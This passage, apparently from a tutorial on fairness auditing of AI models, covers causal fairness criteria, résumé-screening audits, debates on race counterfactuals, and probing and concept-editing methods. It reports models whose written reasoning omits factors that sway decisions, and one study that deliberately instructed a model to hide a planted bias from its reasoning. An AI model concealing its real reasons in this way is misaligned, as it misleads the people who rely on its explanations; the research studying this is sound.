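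**Proxy discrimination** starts from trust. Every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy, which here has a narrower meaning than elsewhere: a variable that depends on the attribute and that the analyst has decided should not affect the prediction. A predictor *R* shows no proxy discrimination based on proxy *P* if

P(*R* | do(*P* = *p*)) = P(*R* | do(*P* = *p*′)) for all values *p* and *p*′.

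The criteria differ in how they treat variables that the analyst hasn't classified. Suppose an analyst declares Maria's experience a resolving variable and her name a proxy, but overlooks the hockey club. The 4 points that depend on the club count as unresolved discrimination but not as proxy discrimination.

The formula intervenes on the proxy and never on the protected attribute. Kilbertus and colleagues give practical reasons for this. An intervention on someone's race or gender is hard to define and no randomised trial could carry one out, whereas a name is well defined and an experimenter can replace it. Datasets also tend to contain only imperfect measurements of the attribute, so it makes sense to distinguish the attribute from its visible traces.

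Their criterion leads to a surprising result about deleting proxies. Let *A* be the attribute, and suppose that another feature *X* depends on both the attribute and the proxy, while the model is a weighted sum of the two inputs:

*X* = α*A* + β*P* + noise, *R* = λ₁*P* + λ₂*X*.

If the auditor sets the proxy to *p*, its total contribution to the prediction is (λ₁ + λ₂β)*p*. With β = 2 and λ₂ = 1, a model that doesn't receive the proxy (λ₁ = 0) fails the test, because each unit of the proxy still moves the prediction by 2 through *X*. A model that gives the proxy a weight of −2 passes, because that weight exactly cancels the influence through *X*. The attribute's own influence on *X*, which is α, remains in both models, and this criterion permits it.

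Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that no test based only on the joint distribution of the data can determine in general whether a predictor shows unresolved discrimination. Two causal graphs can produce the same joint distribution even though the attribute affects the prediction only through a resolving variable in one graph and bypasses that variable in the other.

**Counterfactual fairness**, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, applies to individuals. A prediction for a person with attribute *a* and features *x* is fair if its distribution would be the same had the attribute been *a*′:

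P(*R*[*A*=*a*] = *r* | *X*=*x*, *A*=*a*) = P(*R*[*A*=*a*′] = *r* | *X*=*x*, *A*=*a*).

Everything that depends on the attribute changes too, so the model fails this test for Maria by 20 points. A later version by Silvia Chiappa counts only the paths that the analyst considers unfair. If the analyst considers the path through experience fair, the model fails by 10 points. Both versions are demanding because they require a causal model detailed enough to predict what a particular person's life would have been like if the attribute had been different.

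### An audit that separates qualifications from names

*PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) applies path-specific effects to AI résumé screening. Earlier audits usually inserted a name into an existing résumé, which breaks the real-world connection between names, careers and education. Yu and colleagues instead built 60,884 artificial résumés whose features vary together roughly as they do in the US population. They took gender, race, age, state and education from a 2023 census survey of employed people aged 18 to 44, and years of experience from a model trained on a long-running household survey. They drew first names according to gender and age, and surnames according to race. They then used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé, so nothing in the text beyond the profile's details depended on who the applicant was.

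The dataset covers 17,632 nurses, 16,188 schoolteachers, 13,370 software developers, 7,784 accountants and 5,910 construction labourers. Four language models scored the text résumés from 0 to 100 against a job description. Four vision-language models scored pictures of the same résumés with and without a computer-generated photo of the applicant. Testing both gender and race gave 120 combinations of model, occupation, format and attribute.

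Yu and colleagues split the indirect effect into a qualifications path, through education and experience, and a name-and-address path. To see how, write S(*d*, *q*, *n*) for the average score when the direct influence is that of gender *d*, qualifications are those typical of gender *q*, and names and addresses are those typical of gender *n*. In this simplified notation, with M for men and F for women,

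- direct effect = S(M,F,F) − S(F,F,F)
- qualifications effect = ½[S(M,M,M) − S(M,F,M)] + ½[S(M,M,F) − S(M,F,F)]
- name-and-address effect = ½[S(M,M,M) − S(M,M,F)] + ½[S(M,F,M) − S(M,F,F)].

The halves average over both orders, because the result can depend on which path the auditor switches first. This is the Shapley method again, with two players.

The table gives some of the estimates for gender. Positive numbers favour men, and an asterisk marks an estimate whose 95% confidence interval includes zero.

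| Occupation and model | Total | Direct | Name and address | Qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers, GPT-4o-mini | −0.03* | −0.88 | −0.78 | +1.63 |
| Teachers, Llama 3.1 8B | +0.98 | +0.09* | +0.05* | +0.83 |
| Accountants, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (text) | +1.08 | +5.25 | −6.21 | +2.03 |
| Nurses, Qwen2.5-VL, with photo | +0.29 | −0.14* | +0.60 | −0.18* |
| Construction labourers, InternVL2, no photo | +0.07 | +0.14 | −0.07 | +0.01* |
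| Construction labourers, InternVL2, with photo | +7.16 | +7.36 | −0.39 | +0.19 |

GPT-4o-mini gave male and female software developers practically the same average score. But men gained 1.6 points through their qualifications and lost about as much in other ways, which an auditor who looked only at the total effect would have missed. Yu and colleagues found this kind of cancellation, with significant direct and indirect effects and a total close to zero, in 6 of the 120 cases. In another 6 cases, including the teachers in the table, only the path through qualifications was significant. In 6 more, including the nurses, only the path through names and addresses was significant. Both paths were significant in 53 cases.

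Most of the effects were small. For text résumés, the total effect of gender never exceeded 2.8 points out of 100. Race had a larger effect in one model, Mistral 7B, which scored White accountants 4.3 points lower than non-White ones. Adding photos strengthened the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons, with the largest increase for InternVL2 and construction labourers.

Yu and colleagues found a significant direct effect in 49 of the 80 cases in which the résumé had no photo and stated neither gender nor race. They conclude that the models infer the attribute from names or other details and then use it. But by their own definition, anything a model infers from a name counts as part of the name-and-address path, not the direct effect. If the mediators and age were recorded exactly, the direct effect of gender on a model's decision about a text résumé would have to be zero, because the text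 contains nothing else that depends on gender.

A likely explanation is that the analysis sorted first names into a few broad groups, such as "female-typical" and "neutral". Men's and women's names still differ within each group, which would show up as a direct effect. The calculation also needs scores for men with women's names, and there are few such men. This shortage seems to have distorted the accountants' results, since +5.25 and −6.21 are huge for that dataset and nearly cancel.

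Adding the two together is safer. For the software developers, the sum is −1.66, against +1.63 for qualifications, so the effects still nearly cancel. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their method on models with a deliberately planted bias. They also point out that other auditors might sort the variables differently. For instance, an employer that needs staff in a particular state could argue that the address is a qualification.

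### Can race change on its own?

All these definitions assume that it makes sense to set someone's race or gender to another value. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), the legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that this assumption is wrong in the case of race. The title refers to a 1984 comedy sketch in which Murphy puts on white make-up to find out how New York treats him as a white man. In audit studies, researchers follow the same logic when they send employers matching résumés that differ only in the name. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that people can carry out such manipulations, but objects that they are not manipulating race.

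Kohler-Hausmann says most academics and judges claim to hold a social-constructivist view of race. On this view, slavery, colonisation, segregation and immigration law created racial categories, which are not biological facts, and present-day institutions maintain them. Being Black in the United States then partly means having a position in these social relations, so it is not a trait, like a shade of skin, that could be added to an otherwise complete person. Race also shapes how others interpret everything else about someone, so two people who are "identical except for race" still differ in ways that matter, and a test that changes only a name reduces race to one of its signs.

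Holding the location of an arrest fixed doesn't hold fixed what the location signifies. Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate this with a prosecutor who reads the files of two arrestees, one Black and one White. The police arrested both in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, which makes the Black arrestee "expected" and the White one "unexpected".

The resulting dilemma for auditors, according to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), is that a test should vary whatever constitutes race and control for whatever is distinct from it, but there may be no firm boundary between the two. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) extends the criticism to causal methods for fair machine learning. It objects to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of employment cases, in which the question is whether the employer would have acted the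 same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same.

Kohler-Hausmann also argues that "discrimination" both describes an action and condemns it, as "cruel" does, so no measured effect can establish discrimination without a view about what is fair. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2025) say in *What is perceived when race is perceived* that empirical tests are possible but depend on a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment, and that researchers rarely state either theory.

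### Replies to the objection

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow accept that society constructs race, but they argue that researchers can still study its effects by changing one part of it at a time. They describe race as a "bundle of sticks" that includes a person's name, dialect and neighbourhood. Nobody can swap the whole bundle, but a researcher can change one stick and measure what happens. James Greiner and Donald Rubin instead suggest manipulating the decision-maker's perception of race, which an experimenter can change at a definite moment.

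Weinberger thinks neither proposal explains why audit studies work. If a name were simply a part of race, any change of name would work. But a name matters because of the information it conveys, so researchers choose names with great care. For a well-known study of American employers, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan rejected Maurice and Jerome because people in a survey didn't perceive them as Black names, even though they are disproportionately common among Black Americans.

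Weinberger calls this kind of experiment a signal manipulation. It involves a category *C* (such as race), a signal *S* that reliably tracks *C* (such as a name), and an outcome *Y*. The experimenter leaves *C* unchanged but sets *S* to the value it would have had if *C* were different. An ordinary intervention would instead set the name without regard to race, so the name would no longer indicate race. The experiment changes only the name, but it measures an effect of race because the name influences employers only as a sign of race.

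The account is compatible with race being a social construct. Weinberger compares race to a painting's authenticity, which is valuable only because people have agreed to value it. A researcher can't turn a forgery into an original, but can find out how much buyers will pay for authenticity by labeling an original as a forgery, even though authenticity is more than a label.

Weinberger concedes that this approach fails in some cases. Academics restaged the first US presidential debate of 2016 with actors of the opposite sex, who copied the candidates' words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male "Clinton" more than the original, partly because he smiled so much. But audiences judge smiling differently in men and women, so perhaps a fair test should have changed the smiling too, then the tone of voice, and so on. When the list of such signals has no end, changing someone's gender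 can't be distinguished from changing everything about them.

In other cases the list is short but contested. If a firm dismisses a man for being married to a man, we could compare him with a woman married to a man, whom the firm would have kept, or with a woman married to a woman, whom it would also have dismissed. Choosing between these comparisons requires a view on whether sexual orientation is part of the social category of sex.

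A more recent reply rejects an assumption that both sides share, namely that a causal effect of race must hold everything else equal. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, defines a whole family of effects. Let *y*(*z*, *v*) be the average response to a file with race *z* and other features *v*. At one extreme is the all-else-equal effect, which uses a single mix of features ρ for both groups. At the other is the within-race effect, which gives each group its own mix, *q*₁ or *q*₀:

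all-else-equal effect = Σ ρ(*v*) [*y*(1, *v*) − *y*(0, *v*)]

within-race effect = Σ *q*₁(*v*) *y*(1, *v*) − Σ *q*₀(*v*) *y*(0, *v*).

For the lender that decides by postcode, the all-else-equal effect is zero, because two applicants from the same postcode always get the same decision. The within-race effect is the whole 60-point gap in approval rates.

Leavitt recalculated the results of an experiment on whether Hispanic voters in the United States favour Hispanic candidates. There was a detectable preference when each candidate had the traits typical of their group, but not when all else was equal.

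Other effects fall in between, holding some features fixed and letting others vary. Leavitt's examples include medical research that follows a definition from the US Institute of Medicine. This research compares Black and White patients in the same state of health but lets income differ as it does in reality, because illness justifies a difference in care and poverty does not.

Leavitt shows that one can study race as a social category without giving up causal methods. But if the features come from real applicants and the model doesn't receive race as an input, the within-race effect is just the gap between the groups' average outcomes. An auditor can use it to learn how that gap arises only by choosing what to hold fixed.

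### What the objection means for each kind of intervention

Kohler-Hausmann's objection applies most strongly to changing the person in the world. It isn't clear which change the auditor means, since a candidate who lost a job last week is not asking what would have happened if she had lived her whole life as someone of another race. Much of *PopResume* is still valid despite the objection. Its total effect for gender amounts to a comparison between men and women of the same age and race, which a reader can accept without believing that anyone's gender could have been different. Splitting that effect into paths depends more heavily on causal assumptions.

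Changing the signals in an input is less exposed to this objection, at least for a short document. A model that scores a résumé knows nothing about the applicant except what the résumé contains, so the list of signals is finite. This is close to the situation where Weinberger thinks causal tests work best. But the objection still applies to interpreting the results. Names that suggest race also suggest social class, as *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2ᴷ audit experiments with binary response* (2025) points out, so a difference in scores might reflect either. Weinberger admits that manipulating signals cannot separate the two. Longer texts also contain more signals. In a long personal statement, gender may affect how a reader takes a boast, a joke or an apology, much as it affected the smiling in the debate.

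An auditor who changes a model's encoding of race claims only that the model represents something corresponding to race and that altering it changes the decisions. The auditor doesn't have to settle whether a person's race could have been different, but still has to decide what counts as part of race. Human writing mentions race together with neighbourhoods, schools and income, so when a model is trained on it, its encodings of all four may overlap.

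Leavitt describes a similar problem with human decision-makers. A name that changes the race they perceive may also change their guesses about the person's income or background, and the researcher can't control which of these perceptions change together. An auditor has somewhat more control over a model, and can try to change its encoding of race while keeping its encoding of neighbourhood fixed. Whether the auditor should do this depends on whether they count neighbourhood as part of race.

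The same choice affects any comparison between concepts. If Maria's auditor lets experience change along with gender, gender is worth 20 points, but 10 of those are also an effect of experience. Ranking gender against experience would then count those 10 points for both. If the auditor holds experience fixed, gender is worth 10 points, the same as two years of work.

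## How is a concept changed in the input?

Being a woman lowered Maria's score as much as losing two years of experience. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan made the same kind of comparison for real employers. They answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. They randomly gave half of the résumés a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other half a distinctively Black one, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. An extra year of experience raised the callback rate by about 0.4 percentage points, so having a White name rather than a Black one raised it about as much as eight extra years of experience.

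Of the 1,323 employers, 111 favoured the White applicants and 46 favoured the Black ones. The rest treated both groups equally, and most of these employers called no applicants.

### The same file under two names

This experiment is easier to run on a model because it can score the same résumé under two names without any memory of the first version, whereas an employer would notice the repetition. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) uses 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles, written for 6,006 real job postings. The profiles in each pair have the same education, employment history, age and gender, and differ only in name. The average difference between the two decisions is an estimate of the causal concept effect.

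A single pair of names is not enough, because the result might be specific to those names. In the original experiment, callback rates for Black women's names ranged from 2.2% for Aisha to 9.6% for Ebony, a wider spread than chance would easily explain. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) therefore combines first names and surnames into around 500 full names per group, and *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) rotates the names across its 150 scenarios.

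Audits of this kind have produced conflicting results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites one in which hiring emails favoured White over Hispanic applicants, though the pattern depended on the prompt. It also cites a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran covering hiring, lending and medical triage, in which none of 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Whether the researchers asked for ratings or rankings affected the results about as much as the applicants' demographics did. A name swap tested with only one prompt is therefore weak evidence for or against discrimination.

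### Edits written by a language model

Many concepts have no single word that an auditor could swap. Formal writing, for example, shows throughout a text. Auditors can instead ask a language model to write two versions of an input, one with the concept and one without it, and to leave everything else unchanged.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) also automate the choice of concepts. They look for concepts that shift a model's decisions but the model doesn't cite in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. They call these "unverbalized biases" and use "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or unfair. Their method has five steps.

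1. **Propose concepts.** The program sorts the inputs into ten groups of similar texts and shows a language model three from each. That model lists features that might sway a biased person, with an instruction for adding each one and another for removing it. It never sees the tested model's decisions.
2. **Write the pairs.** A second language model follows the instructions and produces two versions of each input.
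3. **Check the edits.** A third model grades up to 100 pairs per concept on a five-point scale. A concept stays only if at least 75% of its pairs change little or nothing else that matters.
4. **Count the flips.** The tested model decides on both versions, and the program counts how often its decision changes in each direction.
5. **Read the reasoning.** Another model checks whether the tested model gave the concept as a reason. The program drops the concept if this happens in more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. An earlier check drops concepts that the model already cites that often for the original inputs.

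### Counting decisions that flip

Suppose the auditor has 2,500 pairs of loan applications. The model approves 224 people only in the version with the concept and 131 only in the version without it. The effect is (224 − 131)/2,500, or 3.7 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether the two counts differ by more than chance would explain. With *b* flips in one direction and *c* in the other, the test statistic is

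(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

Here it is about 24. If flips in both directions were equally likely, a value that large would occur less than once in a million tries.

If an auditor tests 100 concepts that have no effect on a model's decisions, each at the usual 5% significance level, an average of five will appear to have an effect by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide 5% by the number of concepts tested (the Bonferroni correction), which gives a threshold of 0.05% for 100 concepts.

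To save money, the program starts with 200 inputs and doubles the number at each stage. A concept can pass early, but only on much stronger evidence. With 100 concepts, a result halfway through the data needs a p-value below about one in a million. The program abandons a concept once its chance of reaching significance falls below 1%. Together, these rules cut the total cost by about a third.

McNemar's test detects only an imbalance between the two directions of change. If changing a name turned 150 rejections into approvals and 150 approvals into rejections, the statistic would be zero, although 300 people's results had changed. This can happen in practice. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) swapped names on résumés and had four models write nearly a million summaries. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same, but the evaluative language varied with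 the name, mainly at the extremes. In a simulated hiring process, this made decisions less stable without consistently favouring one group, a pattern that ordinary fairness audits might miss. Some flips are just randomness in the model's output, so an auditor needs to run identical inputs twice for comparison before interpreting the flips.

### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). Each model made decisions on 1,336 résumés for a software engineering job, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The search found 52 effects, ranging from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and averaging 3.4. The table gives some of the larger ones.

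| Task and model | Change in the application | Effect on acceptance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Loans, Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority instead of majority ethnicity | +6.0 |
| Loans, Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority instead of majority religion | +3.7 |
| Loans, Gemma 3 27B | Flawless English instead of frequent errors | +4.8 |
| Loans, Gemma 3 27B | Formal instead of casual tone | +4.4 |
| Admissions, QwQ-32B | Female instead of male | +6.0 |
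| Hiring, QwQ-32B | Spanish language skills added | +4.0 |

The religion edit changed one sentence about the applicant's affiliation. In one pair, Claude treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other, though the finances were identical. Claude cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision flipped, so its reasoning usually didn't reveal the effect.

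Every gender effect favoured women, and every race or ethnicity effect favoured the minority group. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this. The effects of English errors and casual tone are useful findings because an auditor working from a list of protected attributes might never have tested for them, yet errors in English could easily be a proxy for national origin.

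About a third of the 52 effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. The intervals are probably too wide, because their formula assumes two independent samples and ignores the pairing. A separate check gives better reason to trust the method. Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise particular concepts and to hide this in its reasoning. The search found 34 of the 40 biases and identified the direction of all 34 correctly.

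The fifth step makes the search less suitable for finding proxy discrimination in general. In one hiring test, better English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, far more than anything in the table, but the program discarded it because the model openly cited it. Grok had no reported effects in university admissions, mainly because its reasoning mentions applicants' backgrounds so often. A model can openly rely on a proxy, so an auditor who wants to rank concepts by their effect should leave out the fifth step.

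### Comparing effects with explanations

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) measure how well the concepts a model cites in its explanations match its behaviour. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 had to choose which of two nurses was better qualified, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personal traits but never gender.

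They calculate two numbers for each concept in a question.

- The **causal effect** is how far the model's distribution of answers moves when an edit changes the concept. They measure the distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and average it over the alternative values of the concept.
- The **explanation-implied effect** is the share of the model's explanations that present the concept as a reason.

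A model's faithfulness score is the correlation between the two across concepts. On 30 ambiguous questions designed to reveal social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The sample was small and the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so this ranking could easily be wrong. On 30 medical exam questions, all three scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.50.

One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks which is incompetent. The men's wealth had a causal effect of 0.64 on GPT-4o's answers, but none of its explanations mentioned wealth. All of them mentioned the men's tasks, which had an effect of only 0.03.

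GPT-4o nearly always declined to choose when the men's wealth was stated, and often picked the man who was asking for help when the edit removed that information. This doesn't mean that it was prejudiced against poor people. The divergence measures only the size of the change, so a model that becomes cautious around a social label can score as high as one that penalises a group. An auditor has to look at which answers changed to distinguish the two. For GPT-3.5, swapping the men's wealth more than doubled the chance that it called the man asking for help incompetent, and here the bias was against the rich man.

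### When an edit changes more than one thing

Names that suggest race can also suggest class, so Bertrand and Mullainathan looked up how many mothers of babies with each name had finished high school. If employers were reacting to class, names with better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks. Those names received slightly fewer in all four combinations of race and sex. With only about nine names per group, this is at best weak evidence that employers weren't reacting to class.

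Models differ in what they infer from the same names. *AgentFairBench* (2026) asked four models what a set of names conveyed, and all four identified the intended race every time. One model rated 93% of the Black names as lower in social status, while another rated none that way, so the same edit changes perceived race and class in the first model but only race in the second. Choosing names of similar social class to avoid this can weaken the racial signal that the auditor wants to test. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) cites evidence that people perceive names common among highly educated mothers as less strongly tied to a race.

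Names also suggest an age. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names given to babies born between 1974 and 1979, and audits of language models still use their lists. A model may infer that Jill or Tamika is about fifty, which matters if it has learned different age patterns for the two groups' names.

Edits written by a language model can go wrong in more ways. The quality check in *Biases in the Blind Spot* removed 235 of 556 concepts, or 42%. An edit meant to change a school's prestige often replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a two-year degree from a community college. Another edit made applicants seem older by adding jobs from twenty years ago, which also gave them more experience. None of its pairs passed. Some age tests are hard to fix because a longer career is part of what makes a résumé look older.

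The check isn't perfect either. Its ratings were within one point of a human's for 80% of 75 pairs. Some race edits that passed the check added membership in a historically Black fraternity, although Bertrand and Mullainathan had avoided such affiliations because they may convey more than race.

Matton and colleagues checked 100 of their edits by hand and found errors in 6% of the edits to social questions and 10% of the edits to medical questions. One edit deleted the word "man" but left "he" in the text. Another was meant to swap the races of a Black man and a White woman but also swapped their genders, so any effect of gender would have counted as an effect of race.

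Deleting a concept from the input has the same weakness as a removal audit, because the model may guess the deleted value from other clues. In one medical question, deleting the statement that a patient was anorexic had little effect on the answers, perhaps because the question still said that she refused meals and denied being underweight. Matton and colleagues consider replacement safer, since the model may use the new value instead of guessing the old one.

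### Using several edits for one concept

An auditor can reduce the risk of a misleading edit by changing the same concept in several ways. For gender, Arcuschin and colleagues changed pronouns in some versions and first names in others, or added phrases such as "male Director". The significant effects were all in the same direction, which makes it less likely that they came from one odd phrase. But *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that the choice of cue can change the conclusion. Even lists of names meant to signal the same group, such as Black people, can differ. The study took names from three published lists, and no name appeared on all three for any group.

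As another check, Arcuschin and colleagues generated every pair from scratch three times for nine concepts in the hiring task and tested Gemma 3 12B on them. Each effect kept its direction, and its size typically varied by less than a point. But the four concepts that the search had flagged in earlier runs, including race and gender, had an average effect of 1.6 points, compared with 2.0 points for the five it had not flagged. Willingness to relocate mattered at least as much as race. A protected attribute can therefore have a significant effect and still rank below other concepts.

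Comparing similar concepts can help identify what an edit really changes. To test whether the Spanish effect reflected language skills or ethnicity, Arcuschin and colleagues also added French, German or Mandarin to 200 résumés. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points in four models. French and German made little difference, and Mandarin had a large effect in one model. This suggests that Spanish worked partly as a sign of ethnicity, but none of the effects remained significant after the full statistical correction, and the four models did not include QwQ-32B, where the effect first appeared.

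None of these checks helps with a signal that nobody thought to vary. Using a model to propose concepts widens the search, but the model received only 30 inputs per task and could suggest only concepts it identified as possible sources of bias. Auditors can add their own concepts to the list.

### Testing closed models

The practical advantage of input edits is that the auditor needs only the model's answers. Companies offer many models only as a paid service and keep the internal numbers secret, so outsiders cannot intervene on them. Four of the seven models in *Biases in the Blind Spot* were offered this way. The study cost about $5,000. For a new task with 1,000 inputs and 100 concepts, Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that preparing the edits would cost $80 to $200 and testing each model would cost $10 to $350.

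Input edits also leave the model unchanged. If a real person could have sent the edited application, the auditor sees the decision that person would have received. An internal intervention might put the model into a state that no application would produce.

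## How is a protected attribute located and changed inside a model?

Setting Maria's internal gender estimate to zero was easy because the example had a number labelled *g*, but real networks have no such labels. Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, represents each word or word fragment at each layer with 2,048 activations, and many of them may carry a little information about gender. An auditor first has to find out how the model encodes the attribute, and can then change that encoding and run the rest of the model as usual.

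To compare the methods on the same numbers, suppose a hiring model has a layer with two activations, written *h* = (first, second). Half the applicants are women, whose activations average (1.2, 1.6), and half are men, whose activations average (−0.6, −0.8). Within each group, the two activations are independent and normally distributed, with a variance of 1 for the first and 4 for the second. The model's score is the sum of the two activations, and the employer interviews everyone who scores above 1.

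### Probes and differences of means

An auditor can use a linear probe to test whether a layer contains information about the attribute. This requires a contrast set, in this case applications from women and from men.

1. Run the model on every application and record the activations at one layer.
2. Fit a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that an applicant is a woman as 1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)). Here *w* is a list of weights, *w*·*h* is the weighted sum of the activations, and *b* is a constant.
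3. Test the probe on applications that played no part in fitting it, and repeat for other layers.

In the example, the best weights are (1.8, 0.6), and the probe correctly identifies the group of 86% of applicants. This is evidence that the model encodes the group, but not that it uses the group to make decisions. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) point out in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* that establishing use probably takes an intervention.

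A simpler way to get a concept direction is to subtract one group's average activations from the other's and rescale the result to length 1:

*u* = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / |*m*₁ − *m*₀|.

In the example, dividing the difference, (1.8, 2.4), by its length, 3, gives *u* = (0.6, 0.8). Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, describe this as the standard method for modern language models. Their contrast set consists of short artificial decision scenarios in which names, pronouns or explicit statements convey a person's race and gender.

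The two methods give different directions. The probe puts three times as much weight on the first activation as on the second because the first is less noisy, even though the groups' averages differ more on the second. The probe's weights are better for guessing an applicant's group, but moving an average woman's activations along *u* can turn them into an average man's.

### Concept activation vectors

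Once the auditor has a direction, the least invasive test checks whether a tiny push along it would raise or lower the model's score. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced this test, called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), for image classifiers.

The auditor collects examples of a concept, such as pictures of striped things, along with some random pictures, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations at one layer. The concept activation vector *v* is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept. For an input *x*, the model's sensitivity to the concept is the directional derivative

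*S*(*x*) = ∇*s*(*h*(*x*)) · *v*,

where *s* is the model's score for a class, such as "zebra", and ∇*s* lists how fast the score changes with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of inputs in that class for which *S*(*x*) is positive.

Even random pictures produce a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a different random set each time. They accept a concept only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. With this check, about 30 pictures per concept could be enough. Using this method, they found that a widely used image classifier was sensitive to "female" when it recognised aprons, although gender was not one of its categories.

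Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on a task where they had a good idea of the right answer. They printed captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and varied how often the captions were wrong from one network to the next. Each network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both, and they inferred which it used from its accuracy on pictures without captions. The TCAV scores closely matched these accuracy results. Fifty people shown saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence a prediction, identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

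TCAV scores are a poor basis for ranking concepts by the size of their effect because they count only the sign of each sensitivity. In the hiring example, each activation adds its full value to the model's score, so ∇*s* = (1, 1) for every applicant. A vector in the direction of the probe's weights gives a sensitivity of about 1.26 and a TCAV score of 100%. If the model's score were a thousand times less sensitive to both activations, the TCAV score would still be 100%. Kim and colleagues note that one could use the size of the sensitivities instead, but a derivative describes only the effect of a very small change, which may not flip any decisions.

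### One edit by hand

To see what the decision would be if the model's reading of gender were neutral, the auditor has to change the activations. Affine concept editing moves them along the concept direction until the reading reaches a chosen target. Karvonen and Marks use the midpoint between the two groups:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*u* − *b*)*u*, where *b* = ½(*m*₁·*u* + *m*₀·*u*).

The projection of the activations onto the direction, *h*·*u*, roughly measures how female the model's encoding of the applicant is. In the example, it averages 2.0 for women and −1.0 for men, so the midpoint *b* is 0.5.

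Take a woman with *h* = (2, 1). Her score is 3, so she gets an interview.

1. Her projection is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0, which is typical for a woman.
2. This is 1.5 above the midpoint, so the edit subtracts 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.9, 1.2).
3. Her edited activations are (1.1, −0.2).
4. Her score falls from 3 to 0.9, and she no longer gets an interview.

An older and cruder edit sets the projection to zero. It subtracts 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which leaves (0.8, −0.6) and a score of 0.2. The extra 0.7 points don't measure neutral treatment, because zero is an arbitrary point on the scale. In this model, it is closer to the men's average than to the women's.

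The edit also changes more than gender. Suppose the model encodes work experience in the first activation.

| | Activations | Gender reading | Experience reading | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 2 | 3 |
| Gender moved to the midpoint | (1.1, −0.2) | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Gender set to zero | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Gender moved to the midpoint, experience held fixed | (2, −0.875) | 0.5 | 2 | 1.125 |

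Moving the applicant to the midpoint cut her experience reading almost in half because the directions for gender and experience overlap. Edits along *u* leave only information perpendicular to *u* unchanged. For instance, her reading along (0.8, −0.6) stays at 1.0 through the first two edits. An auditor who wants to hold experience fixed can change the second activation alone, as in the last row. The applicant then scores 1.125 and keeps her interview. Whether gender "changed the decision" therefore depends on whether the auditor lets experience change with it, just as that choice determined whether gender was worth 10 or 20 points for Maria.

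Karvonen and Marks edit every layer and every word or word fragment, for race and gender at once. The formula subtracts both corrections together, so it brings both readings exactly to their midpoints only if the race and gender directions are perpendicular. Before rescaling each direction to length 1, they divide each of its coordinates by the standard deviation of the corresponding activation.

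In early trials, setting the projection to zero worked for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers. Moving the projection to the midpoint did much less harm. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. Auditors need figures like these because an edit that damages the model in general can change its decisions for reasons unrelated to race or gender.

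### Removing every linear trace

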